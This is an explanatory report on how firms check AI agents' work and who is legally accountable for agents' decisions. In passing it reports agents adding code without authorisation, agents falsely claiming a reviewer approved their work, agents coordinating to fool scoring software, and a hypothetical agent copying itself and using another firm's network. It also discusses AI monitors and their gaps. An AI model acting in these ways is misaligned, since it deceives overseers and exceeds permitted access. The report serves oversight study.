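False references are among the easiest errors to find. Checking a report with 150 references, at three minutes each, would take seven and a half hours, a small part of a contract this size. If one reference in ten were false, checking 20 at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Yet the actual report passed through a large consultancy and a government department, and its errors became public only because an outsider who knew the subject read it closely.

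Correcting the references doesn't show whether the analysis was sound, which is harder to establish. If Deloitte is right that the findings didn't change, the nonexistent works never supported those findings and only made the report look well researched. Many readers use references to judge how well researched a report is.

### Four ways of checking

**Sampling.** A firm can give a few randomly chosen outputs a thorough check instead of glancing at them all. If a share *p* of outputs are wrong and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of wrong ones, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of *n* is

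1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of an agent's refund decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 50 has a 64 per cent chance of finding an error, and one who notices half the errors has a 39 per cent chance. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often a common type of error occurs, but it will usually miss a rare, disastrous one. The case for sampling rests more on this arithmetic than on trials with agents, and the managers' scores in Wiles and colleagues' study suggest that the share of errors a reviewer notices can be low.

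A firm can measure *r* by adding known errors to the queue, such as a few false invoices each month. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests agents in a similar way, by building shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Efroni did this because human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating.

**Approval limits.** An agent that can spend up to $500 without permission cannot buy 4,000 lamps in one order, however badly it misreads the stock. The limit caps the loss from a bad order even if nobody can tell that the order is bad. But the payment system has to enforce the limit, because an agent may not obey one that exists only as an instruction. In the sessions that Zhang studied, some agents added code to the main version of a program without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved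 their work. The firm also needs a limit on total spending, since an agent could otherwise place 100 orders of $400 without permission.

Above the limit, the method depends on how carefully the approver checks each request. A manager who gets 40 requests a day may start approving them all, and then the limit only adds a delay.

A second AI can read everything an agent does, which no person can. AISI used a language model as a monitor to search the full record of each tested model's actions for possible cheating. Its staff estimated how many cases the monitor had missed by comparing its results with cases they had found by hand. The US standards agency NIST used a similar tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it detected. Both organisations warn that they probably missed some cases. There is better evidence for having people confirm what an AI checker finds than for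 using the checker alone.

A second agent used as the only check may have the same blind spots as the first. In the workplace test by Barres and colleagues, five models all approved conduct that human reviewers had failed. Agents may also try to deceive an automatic checker. Faisal describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to fool the scoring software.

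In an **outcome audit**, a firm compares an agent's decisions with what happened later, such as whether the lamps sold or the customer came back. This helps when output looks plausible, because a well-written forecast can still turn out to be wrong. Dixon's rule uses this kind of record to adjust an agent's authority, but so far only in simulations.

The recruitment experiment in the Philippines provides better evidence because it measured how many people were still in the job a month later. The drawback of checking outcomes is that some take too long to appear. A firm can use results from after one month to change how it interviews, but the results of a ten-year lease come too late to correct whoever recommended it.

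The methods suit different errors, so a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds would probably want several. It could cap what the agent pays out, have a second agent read every decision, check 50 decisions a month by hand, and find out after a year whether customers who were refused a refund still shop there. Every method except the cap still needs people who can recognise a bad decision.

### Do checkers stay competent?

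In an article for Baylor University, Peter Klein describes what he calls a paradox of automation: as AI takes over more tasks, human judgement becomes more important, but people get fewer chances to develop it. Managers learn by making choices that matter in ambiguous situations and living with the results. If agents do the routine analysis, fewer people get this experience, and judgement may become concentrated in a shrinking group of senior leaders.

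The evidence for the two parts of the paradox differs. Whether human judgement becomes more important depends on how good agents' judgement gets. If an agent decides refunds better than any employee could, a firm loses little when its employees forget how, as long as the agent keeps working and someone would notice if it stopped. Klein's argument is strongest for decisions that agents usually make well, because people then have to step in only for unusual cases, with little recent practice.

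Research on managers supports the point about lost practice, but it is so far mostly theoretical. Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and colleagues argue in the *Academy of Management Review* (reported by Dunham in September 2026) that a manager under time pressure will take a quick answer from AI instead of talking to the people involved in a problem. She then picks up less first-hand knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier exaggerates, and so becomes worse at diagnosing the next problem. They call this "epistemic deskilling". They also describe the opposite, "epistemic upskilling", which happens when managers know they will have to answer for a decision and so think it through.

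The paper explains how managers could lose skill but doesn't show that they have, because the journal publishes theory, not new measurements. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant who reviewed the paper for Dunham's article, thinks the evidence so far suggests that managers are losing skill. He also warns against treating time pressure and accountability as opposites, because a manager can face both at once. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues fits the theory in one respect, because the managers who felt less responsible for the documents also checked them less well. But it measured attention over only 20 minutes, and managers who were less attentive during that time hadn't necessarily lost the ability to be attentive later.

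Measured losses of skill come from other professions. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the fall. Still, a fall of about a fifth within a few months is large for people who had each done thousands of examinations.

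Pilots show a more uneven pattern. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as tracking their position without the map display and deciding what to do next. Those whose thoughts had wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse. If managers are like these pilots, they may still know how to read a budget after years of approving an agent's drafts, but be slower to notice that it is for the wrong project.

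A doctor can compare her findings with a laboratory's, and an airline can score its pilots in a simulator. But few firms have any measure of their managers' judgement from before the agents arrived, so they might not notice if that judgement declined by a fifth.

Beginners may be more at risk than the people in these studies, because they have no skill to fall back on. Lichtinger and Hosseini found that firms adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff. If that continues, some firms will have to choose their senior managers in ten years from a smaller group of people who have ever shared out scarce milk or argued with a supplier. But agents could also give beginners more practice of a different kind, as long as the beginners pick the ideas to test and have to explain the failures. A trainee buyer who can test 30 product ideas in a year sees far more results than one who spends the year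 filling in order forms.

Firms can also keep some work for employees to practise on. If a shop handles 10,000 refunds a month and has employees decide a random 5 per cent of them to monitor its agent, they get 500 decisions a month as practice. They should decide before they see the agent's answer, since otherwise they would only practise agreeing with it. Large decisions are harder to practise because they are rare. A distributor might lease a new depot once in ten years. Its next owner would once have prepared by making many smaller choices about vans, routes and customers, but agents are now taking over those choices.

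## Who answers for a decision an agent makes?

Suppose a grocery distributor's agent signs a ten-year lease on a depot, and half the shops the depot was meant to serve close within two years. Somebody still has to pay the rent, and somebody must have had the power to commit the distributor's money. Both are also true of a good lease, because no landlord hands over the keys without knowing who is bound. Even if an agent chose depots better than any manager, the firm would still need somebody with the power to commit its money and somebody liable for the rent.

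Owners now answer for a company's decisions through their residual control rights, and Peter Klein holds that accountability cannot pass to a machine. He may mean that the law requires a human to answer for those decisions, or that an artificial entity could never be responsible. A legislature can change the legal requirement, as Argentina's government has proposed. Company law already partly answers whether an artificial entity could be responsible at all.

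### What the law requires now

An agent can already commit a firm to a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The parties to the contract are the firms that use the programs, and suing the software would recover nothing because it owns nothing.

Companies need human directors, however. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board, and section 141(b) of its corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. British law is looser, requiring at least one human director but allowing the others to be companies.

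A board can leave nearly all decisions to employees or software, but Delaware's courts still expect it to monitor the company. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. He alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. By the same reasoning, the distributor's directors could let agents buy all its food, but they would be taking a risk if no news of recalls ever reached them.

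Such suits seldom succeed, because the shareholder has to show bad faith. Directors who honestly overestimated an agent would probably not be liable. The duty therefore requires someone to watch the agents but doesn't ensure that this person can judge their work well.

### Air Canada's chatbot and later cases

The best-known ruling on a firm's liability for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

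Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

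The ruling does not bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. But it would be odd if a firm had to answer for a chatbot that gives wrong information about a refund and not for an agent that promises one.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California considered whether the software's supplier could also be liable. Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's screening tools had discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at many firms. In July 2024 the judge allowed him to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made the company their agent in the legal sense. The judge did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated. If the theory holds, a firm that buys an AI agent may share liability with the seller, but neither can shift that liability to the software.

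Mistaken contracts raise a harder problem, because their validity often depends on what a party knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading software had sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. The majority ruled against the platform after considering what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the software could only follow his instructions. When a language model negotiates a lease, no programmer has chosen the terms, so a court would have to consider someone else's knowledge, perhaps that of the manager who gave the agent its task.

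### Milei's companies without people

In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new legal category for corporations operated by AI agents in a *Financial Times* opinion piece. His government sent a bill to Congress in late May, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill would replace the companies law in force since 1972. El Cronista explains that Argentine law does not currently provide for a company without persons, whether humans or other companies that humans represent.

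The bill introduces a *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, which Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes as one that operates with AI and needs no employees. The original text let companies use AI to make administrative decisions without requiring a person to be responsible for them. The company would be the legal person and the AI would run it, so the company could replace the model without changing who owed its debts. Some reports describe this, less accurately, as legal personality for AI.

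The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the proposal would give machines general access to financial, economic and political systems, according to *A Company That Was Nobody*, an essay in favour of the idea. Whoever controls a company can use it to open bank accounts, buy property and sue people. Milei replied by quoting Harari's book, which describes how humans have always used fictions to organise collective work. But people acted on behalf of those earlier fictions, and Harari worries about removing those people.

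The essay bases its case on the history of limited liability, the rule that investors can lose only what they put in. When the Dutch East India Company sold shares in 1602, a maid called Neeltgen Cornelis bought some for 100 guilders, or 200 days' wages. The rule made it safe for people like her to invest in a risky venture. The essay credits its spread in the nineteenth century with much of the modern escape from poverty, but admits that there is no control group to test this against. Even if the essay is right about this, the history gives little support to its proposal, because investors in ordinary companies already have this protection and an agent has no savings to protect.

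In June Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told the Senate there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026). The objections to the reform concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026). According to Diario Judicial (2026), the most delicate legal point was how to attribute intention, liability and proof once a business has no human operators.

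The Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* summarises a committee hearing on 11 August. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, said the bill served only to limit business owners' liability so that they would answer for nothing. In response to concerns about money laundering, the head of the state's financial intelligence unit said the bill would keep and strengthen the existing controls. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders were leaving the country because laws such as Delaware's were closer to commercial life. But Delaware's corporation law requires human directors, so it is stricter than the bill was on this point.

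The government changed its position eight days later. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She spoke of a "concrete, physical, human" control. But she also said a company's administration should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems, and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that either a human or a legal person, such as another company, would be enough. If the final text allows this, one company could answer for another, and a claimant might have to go through several companies to find a human being.

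The retreat did not satisfy the critics. On 27 September, when the plan was still a bill, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts who called it a leap into the void.

A separate bill in Argentina's lower house goes into more detail. The Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* would give automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, on these conditions:

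- The company must always have a responsible human who lives in Argentina and answers for the lawful working of the system.
- If the post stays empty for 30 days, limited liability lapses for debts that arise during the vacancy. Administrators and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy must pay those debts themselves.
- Companies above a certain size or level of risk must insure against harm to others.
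- The company must keep records that let a court reconstruct its important automated decisions.

Suppose the post has been empty for 35 days when an agent orders $200,000 of frozen food that the company can't pay for. The supplier could claim the money from the shareholders who left the post vacant. The rule gives owners a strong reason to fill the post, though not necessarily with someone who understands the system.

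### The Algorithmic Corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. They propose this because the law first has to establish which AI did something. In their opening story, a householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

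Under the proposal, an action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents. A distributor's manager might, for example, let one agent order up to $500 of milk a day but let no agent sign a lease. Every certified action could be traced to an owner, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

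The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that when AI causes harm, the law should ask how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues, who quote him, reply that human liability will be too weak once agents work for long periods with little supervision, because an agent may do something harmful without telling anyone. They conclude that the law should give the agents themselves a reason to avoid causing harm.

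The A-corp is meant to make AI agents answerable for their decisions by owning what they need, such as money and computing power. If a court fines the company, its agents have less to pursue their goals with, so competent agents should try to avoid fines. They should also refuse to share control with agents that have other goals and might waste the company's resources. Over time, each company should come to act like a single agent with consistent aims. This arrangement doesn't require AI to be conscious.

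Penalties can deter agents only if the agents anticipate them and care about their resources, and the trials in which agents ran businesses give mixed evidence on that. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little because it expected to lose money, so expected losses affected its behaviour. But Luna, which managed a shop in San Francisco, forgot its own attendance rules, and an agent that forgets a penalty can't be deterred by it. None of those trials tested whether a fine would have stopped an agent from invoicing strangers.

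### Firms with no employees

Jerry Davis, who teaches management and sociology at the University of Michigan, uses almost the same name, "algorithmic corporation", for a kind of firm he fears. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) describes it as a firm without people that pursues shareholder value regardless of the consequences. He thinks most of its parts already exist. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. Software hires, pays and dismisses workers on such platforms. Some US nurses use an app to bid against one another for hospital shifts, which go to the lowest bidder. An agent with enough data could find the lowest wage each worker would accept and the highest price each customer would pay.

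Davis also thinks such a firm could hide who controls it. He quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm that controls a legal entity can in effect exercise the entity's rights, including the right to spend money on political campaigns. The requirement for human directors doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to corporations and US law offers other legal forms. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, another legal scholar, described how someone might set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. LoPucki thinks regulation would be nearly impossible anyway, because a company can move to whichever state has the most convenient law.

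Davis is more hopeful about what governments can do. He suggests requiring companies to disclose their owners and directors, and barring non-humans from owning companies. That would deal with the hidden firm, but most of his examples involve companies that already have human directors and shareholders. Nurses would still bid down their wages if every company had a human owner, so governments would have to rely mostly on labour law and consumer protection, which he also recommends.

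### Could responsibility rest on an artificial entity?

Corporations show that an entity without a body can be liable. A company can still owe rent after all its founders have died, and courts can convict it of a crime or order it to pay damages. If responsibility only means compensating people for harm, an AI-run company with enough money can bear it.

A company with little money may take risks that no one liable for the full harm would accept. Suppose an AI-run company owns $50,000 and can earn another $10,000 from a scheme with a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000, which is more than the scheme could earn, so it should not go ahead. But if the harm occurs, the company loses only its $50,000. Its expected gain is therefore 0.95 × 10,000 − 0.05 × 50,000, or $7,000. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986, and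 it applies equally to companies that people run. Compulsory insurance helps, because an insurer covering the whole loss would charge at least $50,000, making the scheme unprofitable. The Argentine deputies' bill would exempt smaller ventures, although these are the most likely to have too little money to cover the harm they cause.

The usual reply to the comparison with corporations is that penalties work through people. A fine costs the shareholders money, and the manager behaves carefully because she expects that they may dismiss her for it. Prison and disgrace also affect only the people involved. On this view, penalising a company is a convenient way to influence people, and a penalty would have no effect without them.

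This is a good argument against a company with neither human owners nor human managers. It is weaker against an A-corp, whose owners would still lose money and could replace the AI manager. They might also watch it more closely than they would a person, since they could not count on it to fear prison. The argument depends, too, on how agents respond to penalties. If they reliably avoided actions that would cost their company money, fines could deter them without a human in between. Klein might say that such agents only react to incentives and don't take responsibility like a person who admits a mistake and feels obliged to fix it. But the law has never required a corporation to take responsibility in that sense before making it pay.

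For now, a firm that replaces its managers' judgement with agents must still keep someone legally responsible for the decisions, but this is a small obstacle because one person can answer for many of them. If a distributor's agents make 600,000 decisions a year and one director, paid $60,000 a year, answers for them all, her salary adds ten cents to the cost of each decision. If she spends all of her 1,800 working hours a year on them, she has about 11 seconds for each.

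The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the director's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system they could hardly control. A creditor or a court would know whom to pursue, but the director's presence would do little to improve the orders. To exercise judgement herself, she would need to see far fewer decisions, have the power to stop them, and know the business well enough to tell which ones to stop.
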